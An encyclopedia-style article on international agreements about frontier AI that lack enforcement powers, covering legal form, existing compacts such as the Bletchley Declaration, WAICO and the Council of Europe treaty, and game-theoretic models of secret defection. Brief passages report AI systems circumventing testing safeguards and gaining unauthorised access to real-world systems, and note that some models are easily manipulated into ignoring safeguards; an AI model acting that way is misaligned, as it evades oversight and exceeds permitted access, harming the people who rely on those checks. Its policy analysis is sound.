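# Intergovernmental compacts on frontier AI without enforcement powers

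## What a compact without enforcement powers is

Governments have begun to make agreements about the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A compact is any such agreement, whether a treaty, a declaration or an organisation's charter. Some compacts create a body to oversee them, such as a secretariat, a panel of experts or a regular meeting of ministers. Almost none gives that body enforcement powers, meaning authority of its own to impose material penalties on a member, such as fines, trade measures or force. If a member breaks its commitments, the body can usually only report the breach.

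### Frontier AI and who builds it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose system can write text, produce software and operate a computer, whereas a narrow one does a single task, such as playing chess or ranking search results. Because AI systems keep improving, a compact that defined the frontier by a fixed level of ability would soon cover ordinary systems.

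The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The money pays for data, specialised staff and compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Compute comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres, and few firms make these chips. Parts of the supply chain are therefore chokepoints, stages with so few suppliers that one firm or state can cut off others' access. A state can exploit a chokepoint through export controls, national laws that forbid the sale of listed goods, software or services to foreign buyers, or require a licence for it.

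OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build leading systems in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI build them in China. Firms elsewhere, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, also make general-purpose models. But Chatham House, a London policy institute, places the United States and China far ahead of everyone else and estimates that together they outspend the rest of the world on AI. It puts private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion and expected AI investment in China in 2025 at $98 billion. The figures are not directly comparable because the American one excludes public money.

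Private companies make most of the important decisions about frontier AI, except in China's state-directed laboratories. A government that signs a compact is therefore promising how companies will behave, and has to get them to comply through law, licensing or persuasion.

### Why governments might want joint limits

Some of the reasons concern accidents. AI systems still fabricate information and write faulty code. Bengio and colleagues consider the danger greater with agents, which act on their own, because people have less chance to step in before a failure does damage. Other reasons concern misuse. Criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyber operations. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

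A more speculative worry is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops in December 2025, judged that AI systems at that time lacked the abilities this would require but were improving in relevant ones, including autonomous operation. Unlike the evidence on cyberattacks, the evidence on loss of control comes from laboratory studies, modelling and theory, and governments can reasonably disagree about how much weight to give it.

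Military advantage differs from all of these because here a government fears that a rival's system will work. Chatham House describes the United States and China as competing for artificial general intelligence or "superintelligence", which would give its owner a strategic advantage that no rival could match.

A government can regulate its own firms alone, but there are two reasons to set limits jointly. One is that harm crosses borders. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, nobody can recall them, so lax rules in one country become a problem for all the others. The other is that caution takes time. In a race to the bottom, competitors cut back safety precautions or oversight to gain an advantage, and a state that slows down alone may fall behind one that does not. A joint limit would let each state slow down without falling behind, provided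 that the others kept to it.

Parties to a compact might defect, which means breaking a commitment, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage over those who keep it. Both kinds of defection occurred under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the warships of five powers. Japan eventually withdrew, while Italy stayed in and misreported the weight of its ships. Secret defection gives the defector an additional advantage because its rivals keep observing the limits.

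### Binding, verified, enforced

An AI agreement may be legally binding, someone may verify compliance with it, and someone may have the power to punish a breach. An agreement can have any of these three properties without the others, but discussions of AI agreements tend to conflate them.

*Binding and Non-Binding Agreements* (Hollis 2020), a set of guidelines for the legal committee of the Organization of American States, defines an agreement broadly as mutual consent to a commitment about future behaviour. It classes a written agreement governed by international law as a treaty, and one whose force is only political or moral as a political commitment. The title does not settle which of the two a document is. The International Court of Justice, for example, once treated the "Agreed Minutes" of a meeting of foreign ministers as a treaty. Verbs are a better guide, since treaties tend to use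 "shall" and political commitments "should" or "intend to", but the safest course is to state the agreement's status in the text.

Whether a compact is legally binding affects how an injured state may lawfully respond to a breach. Any state may at any time resort to retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as cutting off aid. A state injured by a breach of a treaty may also take countermeasures. These would ordinarily violate international law, but the breach excuses them if they are temporary, reversible and proportionate. However, a treaty does not by itself provide anyone to act on the injured state's behalf.

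Verification means gathering evidence on whether members are keeping their commitments. Unlike espionage, it uses methods the parties accept. It ends in a finding, and a body may have full authority to make findings without any authority to act on them.

A body with enforcement powers can punish a violator itself. Under enforcement by members, individual states decide for themselves to impose material penalties, with or without the body's approval. A state that breaks an agreement without a central enforcer can therefore still face penalties.

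The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is a binding text with no enforcer. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) classifies it as legally binding and quite precise, and finds that it delegates almost no legal authority. A party may withdraw if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Most later arms control agreements copied this clause word for word.

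Breaking a political commitment can have consequences even when the commitment has no legal force. North Korea had made such a commitment to suspend uranium enrichment. When it went back on this, Hollis recounts, the United States suspended the aid it had promised in return and encouraged international sanctions. The US State Department had said years earlier, when it sent the Senate an arms treaty and some accompanying non-binding undertakings, that a state that broke one of the undertakings would face "an appropriate political response".

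How much an agreement's legal form matters is open to dispute. Guzman (2003), in *The Design of International Agreements*, observes that binding agreements often have no enforcement mechanism, and that breaking a non-binding one must do the violator some harm if such agreements influence behaviour, as most scholars think they do. Guzman concedes only that, other things being equal, breaking a treaty does the violator more harm. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, likewise separates an agreement's legal form from its provisions for monitoring and for dealing with violators, and treats the depth of its demands as a further variable. Any assessment of an AI compact should consider depth, because states can easily comply with an agreement that asks them to do only what they were already doing.

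A non-binding text can also gain legal force inside a country, because governments sometimes write political commitments into statute. A firm that broke such a statute would face the national regulator and courts, but other governments still could not take the state to court over the original commitment.

Lacking an enforcer is normal in international law. Abbott and colleagues point out that virtually no international institution would count as law if law required a coercive sovereign behind it. Guzman knew of only one non-commercial arrangement, the European Union, in which a state might have to pay money damages for a violation. An AI compact with real enforcement powers would be an exception, and Chatham House regards one as politically untenable at present for both leading powers. It argues that the United States would gain nothing from a treaty constraining its companies, because it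 can regulate them itself if it chooses, and that China cannot accept outsiders' access to confidential model weights and training processes. China's objection is to verification, so it would apply even to a compact without penalties.

An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it, given how the others will respond, without any outside enforcer. Technical standards are an easy example, because a state has good reason to follow them as long as it expects others to do the same. Limits on frontier AI are harder to make self-enforcing, because a state may do better by exceeding them while its rivals comply.

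### The range of powers

There are many possible arrangements between a forum that only hosts discussion and a court that can enforce its rulings. The table lists the powers that an international body may hold, roughly in order of how much authority its members give up.

| Power | What the body may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Convene | Bring members together to talk | Group of Seven |
| Set standards | Write rules or methods for members to adopt | Basel Committee on Banking Supervision |
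| Collect reports | Ask members to account for their conduct, and comment on the answers | UN Human Rights Committee |
| Inspect | Send its own staff to check | International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Censure | State formally that a member has broken its commitments | The same agency's board, which can find a state in non-compliance |
| Suspend or expel | Withdraw the rights of membership for a time or for good | Council of Europe, which expelled Russia in 2022 |
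| Authorise penalties | Permit injured members to impose costs | World Trade Organization |
| Impose penalties | Impose the costs itself | European Union, whose court can fine member states |

The body of a compact without enforcement powers has some or all of the powers ranging from convening members to expelling them, but none stronger than expulsion. Its strongest tool is normally censure, a formal statement that a member has broken its commitments. Suspension and expulsion are the strongest forms of censure.

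The line between compacts with and without enforcement powers is less clear than it appears in the table. An expelled member loses the benefits of membership, which may be very small in a club that only meets once a year and large in one that shares technology or opens markets. Authorising penalties is also a borderline case. When the World Trade Organization rules for a complaining member, that member may withdraw trade concessions of equivalent value from the offender. The organisation removes a legal obstacle, but the member enforces the ruling by raising its own tariffs, and it bears the cost. This right may be of little practical use to a complainant with a small market.

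A body can hold a greater power without holding the lesser ones. The Group of Seven has no inspectors and does little more than convene, but its members excluded Russia in 2014, when it was the Group of Eight. The International Atomic Energy Agency can send inspectors into nuclear plants but depends on the UN Security Council or individual governments to impose any material penalty.

A body with few formal powers can still have considerable influence. Raustiala records that the Basel Committee, which sets standards for how much capital banks must hold, says it has no formal supranational authority and its conclusions have no legal force. Yet its standards are among the best known in finance. Hollis gives another example, the Financial Action Task Force, whose non-binding commitments on terrorist financing have significantly affected what states do. But both examples come from finance, where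 foreign banks may become wary of a state's banks if that state ignores the rules, and there may be no similar pressure in AI.

### Competition and conflict

A compact on frontier AI might restrain competition (the race to build more capable systems) or conflict (coercion, sabotage or war over them). Two states can race for decades without fighting, and one state can sabotage another's data centre while both observe an agreed cap on training.

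To restrain competition, a compact has to affect what states and their firms build, for instance by capping the compute used for a system, requiring tests before release or imposing a wait before the next generation. Such a limit fails if one party secretly builds more. A compact meant to restrain conflict has to affect how states treat each other. It might set up a hotline, oblige members to give notice of alarming events or rule out attacks on data centres. These measures could succeed even if every member kept building as fast as it liked. Arms control has always included both kinds of restraint. Its theorists aimed at stability between rivals, which sometimes meant fewer weapons and sometimes meant letting both sides arm under agreed conditions.

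A government that believes the winner of the AI race will gain a permanent advantage that no rival can counter has a motive to stop the leader by threats or sabotage while it still can, so slowing the race might also make conflict less likely. But a limit that nobody can verify could make conflict more likely, because it gives each side a new reason to suspect the other, and a government that wrongly believes its rival is cheating may take risks it would not have taken without the agreement. The powers a body needs also depend on its task. A body that can only convene governments can do little about a secret training run, but in a crisis it may still give two governments a way to ask each other what is happening.

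## The AI compacts that exist and what they can do to a member

Governments have produced AI compacts quickly since 2023, and most don't even have a procedure for censuring a member. The table compares six that reach beyond a single region. Three are declarations: the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, the Carolina Principles of the Group of Twenty (G20), and a call for control of frontier AI that 22 leaders and ministers published in September 2026. One is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. The other two created new bodies. One set up the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, and the other set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. The last row shows the European Union for contrast, because it can penalise firms and states.

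| Compact | Who belongs | Who reports | Who judges a breach | What can follow | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 states and the EU | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing | No procedure; a government can disown the text |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | States that ratify, in Europe or outside it, and the EU if it ratifies | Each party, within two years and then periodically | Nobody; the parties discuss the reports together | Recommendations, help with settling a dispute | Three months' notice |
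| UN panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members may join the Dialogue | The panel, on the science | Nobody | Debate | A government can stay away |
| WAICO (2026) | 38 founding states | No duty reported | No procedure reported | No penalty reported | No procedure reported |
| Carolina Principles (2026) | G20 | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing | No procedure |
| September call (2026) | 20 states and the President of the European Commission | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing | No procedure |
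| European Union's AI Act (2024) | 27 states | Firms and national authorities | European Commission and EU Court of Justice | Fines on firms and on states | Leaving the EU, normally within two years of notice |

### Declarations that create no body

Britain convened the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and both the United States and China signed the resulting declaration. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They also said that companies developing frontier systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. The governments undertook to identify shared risks, build scientific evidence about them and write national policies, which could differ by country, but they did not promise to limit or delay anything.

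The declaration led to further meetings in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and the Bletchley summit commissioned what became the expert survey by Bengio and colleagues. But in Paris in February 2025, the United States declined to sign the closing statement, as did the United Kingdom, which had hosted the first meeting. Neither broke a commitment, since the Bletchley signatories had promised little more than to keep working together.

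The Carolina Principles are instead meant to promote new technology. G20 ministers endorsed them at a meeting in North Carolina on 2 September 2026. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) describes them as non-binding guidelines, proposed by the United States, that call on governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) is milder than that description, since it contains no advice against new regulators and refers only to "emerging technologies", never to AI by name. Ministers "aim to" apply existing sector-specific rules where appropriate, consider the drawbacks of delaying adoption, and confine new regulation to problems that existing law cannot adequately address. A government that found such a problem could set up a regulator to deal with it without departing from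 the principles.

Most of the document concerns research funding, public procurement and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules), with very little on relations between states. Ministers favour voluntary cooperation and call on members to develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty over the governance of new technology. Members have no duty to report, and no clause covers breaches. They may apply the principles flexibly and according to national circumstances, so it is hard to think of conduct that would clearly violate them. G20 leaders may formally adopt the principles at their summit in Florida later in December 2026. Adoption would give the principles more political weight but no additional means of holding members to them.

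Nineteen days after the North Carolina meeting, a group that included Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which has almost the opposite emphasis. It refers to AI systems that have recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. It calls for transparent safety protocols from companies, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. It also calls on governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents, and on UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when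 AI systems cross capability thresholds.

This is the most ambitious of the six texts on frontier AI, but its signatories do not request a power to censure, suspend or penalise anyone. Even if UN members created the institution exactly as described, it would have no enforcement powers. The word "explore" also leaves every signatory free to decide later that it does not want the institution. The demand on companies is firmer, but testing is mandatory only if a government requires it, and no signatory committed to legislating.

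Another text may follow in 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that it would use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is an attractive venue because both the United States and China belong to it. But it works by consensus, so either could block any wording it disliked. The Carolina Principles are the latest evidence of what all the members will accept.

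### The Council of Europe's treaty

Of the six compacts, only the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI places detailed legal duties on how a state governs AI at home. States outside Europe can also join. The preamble in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) names "other signatories" alongside the organisation's members, and *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* lists the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States among the signatories. A signatory takes on the treaty's duties only once it ratifies, and the treaty enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) accompanied a proposal that the EU ratify, made nine months after the EU signed.

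Each party to the treaty must adopt laws or other measures so that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must have a system for assessing and reducing risks, and it must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a state may choose between applying the treaty's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". This is a large concession for frontier AI because private companies build most of it, and a state could ratify the treaty while changing little about how it treats them.

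Article 3 also contains three exclusions. A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The treaty does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This last exclusion would matter most to an attempt to slow a race, because developers do much of their competing before release.

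Parties report to a Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the states that have joined, and their first report is due within two years of joining. The conference can discuss how the treaty applies, hold public hearings, make recommendations and help parties reach a "friendly settlement" of their disputes. It has no procedure for formally finding a party in breach, so the closest it could come to censure is a critical recommendation. The governments drafting one may be lenient because the conference will discuss their own reports too.

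A person harmed by a European government's use of AI may have a better remedy under an older treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights. If the harm violates the convention, the European Court of Human Rights can hear a complaint, and its judgments bind the state concerned. But the court has no jurisdiction over the United States or China, and complaints about individual rights are a poor way to restrain competition between states.

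### A panel without members and an organisation without duties

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts, who assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts and publish an annual report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring meeting for governments and other interested parties. Neither body has the job of judging states. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a late draft of the resolution that created them, limits both to the non-military domain.

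Even a panel that only writes reports met resistance. In February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on the appointment of its members, and the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), reports that the US representative called the panel and the Dialogue a significant overreach of the UN's competence and objected to any UN attempt to regulate technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. Ukraine abstained because it suspected that the expert nominated by Russia had a conflict of interest. The United Kingdom supported the panel but asked it to agree and publish its procedures for using evidence and handling disagreement. Such a panel can affect policy only if governments trust its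 findings, and the United States, one of the two leading AI powers, had rejected it before it wrote anything.

The UN penalises its members in some other matters, but it has no equivalent penalty for what they do with AI. A state that owes two full years of contributions, for example, loses its vote in the General Assembly. At the same February meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to avoid this.

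WAICO is more substantial, an independent intergovernmental organisation with its own treaty. Twenty-nine countries signed the treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of that month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a report on a ministry press conference, add that China was the first to ratify and that the organisation was still being set up.

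WAICO's founding agreement sets up a Council to take decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that tracks Chinese technical standards, adds that any state may join and that the Council may admit observers. The planned work includes training, joint research, support for the UN and matching countries that want AI technology with suppliers. It also includes harmonising technical standards, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities.

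SESEC's summary contains no rules on voting, disputes, suspension or withdrawal. This is weak evidence that the agreement lacks them, because founding treaties commonly have such rules and a short summary may leave them out. The promises themselves are more informative. Russia's digital ministry told the newspaper Kommersant that the agreement is a framework for voluntary cooperation, subject to each country's own law. Kommersant's *Нейросетям подписали глобальное развитие* reports that members take on no duty to use particular AI models and that the agreement does not regulate technology transfer. Even if the Council had full authority to suspend a member, it would therefore have trouble identifying a commitment that the member had broken.

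The ministry mentioned one activity related to safety, developing common approaches to assessing the performance and safety of AI systems. Military systems would presumably be excluded. Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту* quotes Kazakhstan's description of the agreement as limiting the organisation to AI for civilian purposes. The Council of Europe's treaty and the UN draft have similar limits, so a government that joined all three would have accepted no restriction on AI in its armed forces, where a contest over AI is most likely to turn into conflict.

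WAICO might still gain some influence over its members through what it gives them. Its appeal lies in the AI capabilities it could offer, Veronika Blablová argues in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments from CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies. China has promised developing countries training and has announced regional cooperation centres and an AI-powered weather warning system. Suspension from a body that distributed such things would hurt a poor member more than exclusion from an annual summit. But no other member could put this pressure on China, since China is the main supplier. China may not even need the organisation to apply it. Russia's ministry expects joint projects to rest on separate agreements, and a supplier can end those without a vote of the Council.

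Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, another contributor to the CEIAS collection, expects the influence to come more gradually. Organisations that train officials, set standards and build networks shape what governments regard as good practice, without punishing anyone. Blablová sees a possible safety benefit, because some leading Chinese models are easier to manipulate into ignoring their safeguards than comparable Western ones, and an organisation that encouraged better testing could make widely used systems safer. Blablová also cautions that little is known about how WAICO will work or who will pay for it, and that for now it mostly repackages what China already does with individual countries.

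### Regional bodies and the European exception

Regional organisations have charters with general rules for members that misbehave, but the African Union's continental AI strategy gives the union little to enforce because it is made up of recommendations. The strategy, adopted in 2024, encourages governments to write national strategies, train people and build data infrastructure. The union's founding treaty allows its assembly of leaders to impose political and economic sanctions on a member that fails to comply with the union's decisions and policies. Its best-known sanction is the suspension of governments that seize power in coups.

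The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a guide to AI governance and ethics in the same year. The guide is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that design and deploy AI, with some recommendations for governments. Under ASEAN's charter, a serious breach goes to the summit of its leaders, who decide by consensus. The accused government would normally have a seat at that summit.

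The European Union, unlike these compacts, can enforce its rules. Its AI Act applies to any company that supplies a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine such a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

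The EU can also penalise a member government that fails to apply its law. The Commission takes the government to the EU's Court of Justice, and if the government ignores the judgment, the court can order it to pay a lump sum, a daily penalty or both. In 2024 the court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day of delay, for disregarding an earlier ruling on asylum. Hungary did not pay, so the Commission collected the money by deducting it from EU funds Hungary was due to receive.

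This arrangement would be hard to copy in a compact on frontier AI. European states accepted it over several decades as part of a common market that most of them value highly, and no AI compact offers its members anything comparable. The AI Act also excludes military and national security uses, and research on models not yet on the market. The Commission can fine an American or Chinese company for breaking the rules in Europe, but a company that found the rules too burdensome could keep its newest model out of Europe and continue developing it at home.

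### Who has signed what

G20 ministers endorsed the Carolina Principles on 2 September 2026. On 21 September, the leaders of Canada, Germany and Australia, Türkiye's foreign minister and the President of the European Commission signed the call to explore a new international institution. All five represent G20 members. If the principles discouraged new AI regulators, as press reports say, these members contradicted themselves within three weeks.

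Governments that endorsed both the text favouring light regulation and the text favouring international control did not violate the wording of either. The principles ask members to preserve national sovereignty "while allowing for engagement in international discussions", and exploring an institution is a discussion. But if governments can endorse both texts, neither can constrain them much. Their signatures are better evidence of whom they wanted to be associated with at the time than of what they will do.

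The United States, China, France and the United Kingdom are not among the call's original signatories, although others can still endorse it. None of the most advanced developers has its headquarters in a signatory state, so most of the signatories were asking for controls that other governments would have to impose on their own companies.

Of the six texts, the United States and China have both endorsed only the Bletchley Declaration and the Carolina Principles, neither of which limits how fast they can develop AI. They also have some bilateral understandings. The United States signed the Council of Europe's treaty in 2024 under President Biden and voted against the UN panel's membership in 2026 under President Trump, so a change of government was enough to alter its attitude to international AI bodies. China founded WAICO, which the United States has not joined. The Chinese representative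 also spoke constructively about the UN panel, urging it to make help for developing countries central to its work.

Several smaller states belong to more than one camp. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa helped found WAICO and also signed the September call. South Africa's position on the Carolina Principles is less clear. It is a G20 member, but President Trump had announced that it would not be invited to the 2026 summit, and the principles were issued only on behalf of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill". Georgia joined a European Union statement in support of the UN panel in February 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement in July. In Southeast Asia, at least seven of ASEAN's eleven members have joined WAICO, whereas Singapore signed the September call.

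There is nothing improper in overlapping memberships, as none excludes another. States with little AI industry have good reason to accept training from China while seeking safety standards elsewhere. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that WAICO's first 37 members account for nearly half the world's territory and population, but notes that most of them have limited technological capabilities. Overlapping memberships may make censure less effective, because a government criticised by one body can point to its good standing in another. They could also help if the two leading powers ever wanted common rules, since states that belong to both groups would be natural intermediaries.

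### Whether governments keep their AI pledges

A body that cannot punish may still influence its members if they tend to do what they have promised. The best-known attempt to measure this for summit pledges comes from the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which follows the Group of Seven leading industrial democracies. After each summit the group selects some of the commitments, among them several on AI in recent years, and its analysts look for public evidence of what each member did before the next summit. A member scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. The group averages the scores and converts the average to a percentage:

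compliance = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

A commitment on which every member makes only a partial effort therefore scores 50 per cent. The average can also hide which members complied. The group scores eight parties, the seven states and the European Union. If four comply fully and four partly, the average is 0.5 and the result is 75 per cent. The result is the same if six comply fully and two do nothing. If the United States were one of those two, a pledge to restrain frontier AI would have failed almost completely.

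The scores have further weaknesses as evidence about compacts. Analysts who rely on public sources can see a new law or a funding announcement but would probably miss a secret programme. They can record whether a government kept a promise but cannot easily tell whether it would have acted the same way without one. Most importantly, governments score well on commitments that require little of them. They would probably score well on the Carolina Principles, for example, since most can show that they fund research or consider the cost of regulation. High compliance with such pledges does not show how governments would behave under a limit on training.

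In 2023 the Group of Seven also agreed on a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima Process. Since 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an association of mostly rich democracies, has collected and published companies' own accounts of how they follow the code. These accounts make companies easier to compare. But participation is voluntary and the organisation does not audit the accounts, so a company that disregards the code can describe its practices favourably or not report at all.

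## When states keep a promise that nobody can enforce

A limit on frontier AI would require more of governments than their summit pledges have. Without an enforcer, whether it held would depend on what each government could gain by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, classifies such situations by their payoffs. The table shows three standard games between two states. Each number is an invented payoff to one state, given its own choice and its rival's, and the rival faces the same payoffs.

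| Game | The state's choice | Rival complies | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Comply | 3 | 0 |
| | Defect | 0 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | Comply | 3 | 0 |
| | Defect | 2 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Comply | 3 | 0 |
| | Defect | 5 | 1 |

The games differ only in the payoff for defecting while the rival complies. In the coordination game that payoff is 0, so the agreement is self-enforcing, as technical standards usually are. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives air traffic control guidelines as an example of such agreements but thinks there are very few of them.

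The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but can each catch a hare alone. Complying is still the best reply to a rival that complies, but it is risky because the rival may not. With these numbers, a state should comply only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to comply. A body with no power to punish can be very useful here, because the parties lack only confidence in each other.

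In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by defecting whether its rival cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Promises made beforehand don't help if the states play only once, because each would welcome the other's promise and then defect.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work, is not in a state's own interest, partly because it makes rivals more likely to race too. People who favor racing usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind, and the paper sets out their view as a payoff table of that kind before rejecting it.

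A shared danger can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose that racing risks disaster for everyone, whether one state races or both do, and that each state counts this risk as a loss of 2.5. Defecting alone is then worth 2.5 rather than 5, which is less than the 3 from mutual compliance, so a state does better to comply if its rival does. It should comply if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will. If it counts the loss as 4, it needs to be only one-third sure. But a state that is certain its rival will race still does better by racing, however large the loss, because it faces the same risk of disaster either way.

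This may help explain why recent models reach different results. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats loss of control as a harm to both the developer and its rival, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. Both outcomes are possible in the adjusted table, depending on what each state expects the other to do.

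### How long a breach can stay hidden

States normally deal with each other more than once, which gives a promise some hope even in a prisoner's dilemma. A state that cheats today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. How much this deters it can be worked out from a few quantities:

- T is the payoff per period for defecting alone, R for mutual compliance and P for mutual defection.
- d is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of a payoff one period later. A patient state has a high d.
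- k is the number of periods before others discover a breach.
- c is the cost of censure, which the violator pays once, on discovery.

Assume that both states comply until one discovers a breach, and that both then defect for good. A state that always complies gets R in every period, and the discounted sum is

R ÷ (1 − d)

A state that cheats gets T for k periods. After that it gets P for ever and pays c once:

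T × (1 − d^k) ÷ (1 − d) + d^k × [P ÷ (1 − d) − c]

Compliance pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and collecting the terms in d^k gives the condition

d^k ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P + (1 − d)c)

The numerator is what a state that cheats gains per period while undetected, and the denominator is what it loses per period once caught, including the harm from censure spread over all later periods.

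The prisoner's dilemma in the table has T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, so without censure the right-hand side is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. Suppose d = 0.8. If others discover a breach after one period, d^k is 0.8 and the promise holds, because complying is worth 15 in total and cheating is worth 9. If discovery takes four periods, d^k falls to 0.41 and the promise fails, because cheating is now worth 16.8. To restore compliance, censure would have to impose a loss of about 4.4 on the violator, more than twice what it gains from cheating in a single period.

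| Periods before discovery (k) | d^k | Censure cost needed (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 18.1 |

Censure can therefore make up for slightly slow detection, but as delays grow, it would soon have to hurt a government implausibly badly. Patience helps more, since with d = 0.9 the promise would hold without any censure even if discovery took six periods. How much public condemnation hurts a government is an empirical question, and k depends on how well outsiders can observe chips, data centres and the people who run them.

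Fearon derives an equivalent condition in continuous time, without a term for censure, and points out that a state with worse terms has a lower R, so it is more tempted to cheat. This is a problem for frontier AI because the parties start from unequal positions. A cap that kept the current ranking would give the follower little reason to stay in the agreement, while one that let the follower catch up would reduce the leader's advantage.

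The assumed punishment, permanent retaliation, is also unusually harsh. After a breach, both states would gain by forgiving it and returning to compliance, so a violator that expects forgiveness has less to fear than the formula implies. If states did retaliate permanently, a false alarm could destroy a useful compact.

### When one breach decides the race

This calculation depends on the violator losing the benefits of cooperation in the years after discovery. If a secret project gives a state a lead that nobody can ever close, its rivals may still discover the breach and stop complying, but they can no longer impose that loss by resuming competition.

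Suppose, in the same example, that a cheat who gains a decisive lead receives 5 in every later period and loses nothing from censure. That is worth 25 in total, against 15 for complying and 9 for cheating and being caught after one period. A state would then cheat if it thought its chance of gaining the lead before discovery was above 37.5 per cent. Adding a censure penalty of 4.4 raises this threshold only to about 49 per cent. When discovery takes four periods, the same penalty leaves the state indifferent between complying and cheating, so even the slightest chance of a decisive lead would lead it to cheat.

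An approaching end can undermine cooperation in other ways. If both sides knew which period was the last, each would defect in it because the other could not retaliate afterwards. Neither would then have a reason to comply in the period before, and so on back to the first. Fearon gives this unravelling little weight because states rarely share a known final date. In an AI race, however, the states may cause the end themselves. *To regulate or not* (2019), an early model of the race, assumes that supremacy takes a set number of development rounds to reach and that those who follow safe procedures get there more slowly.

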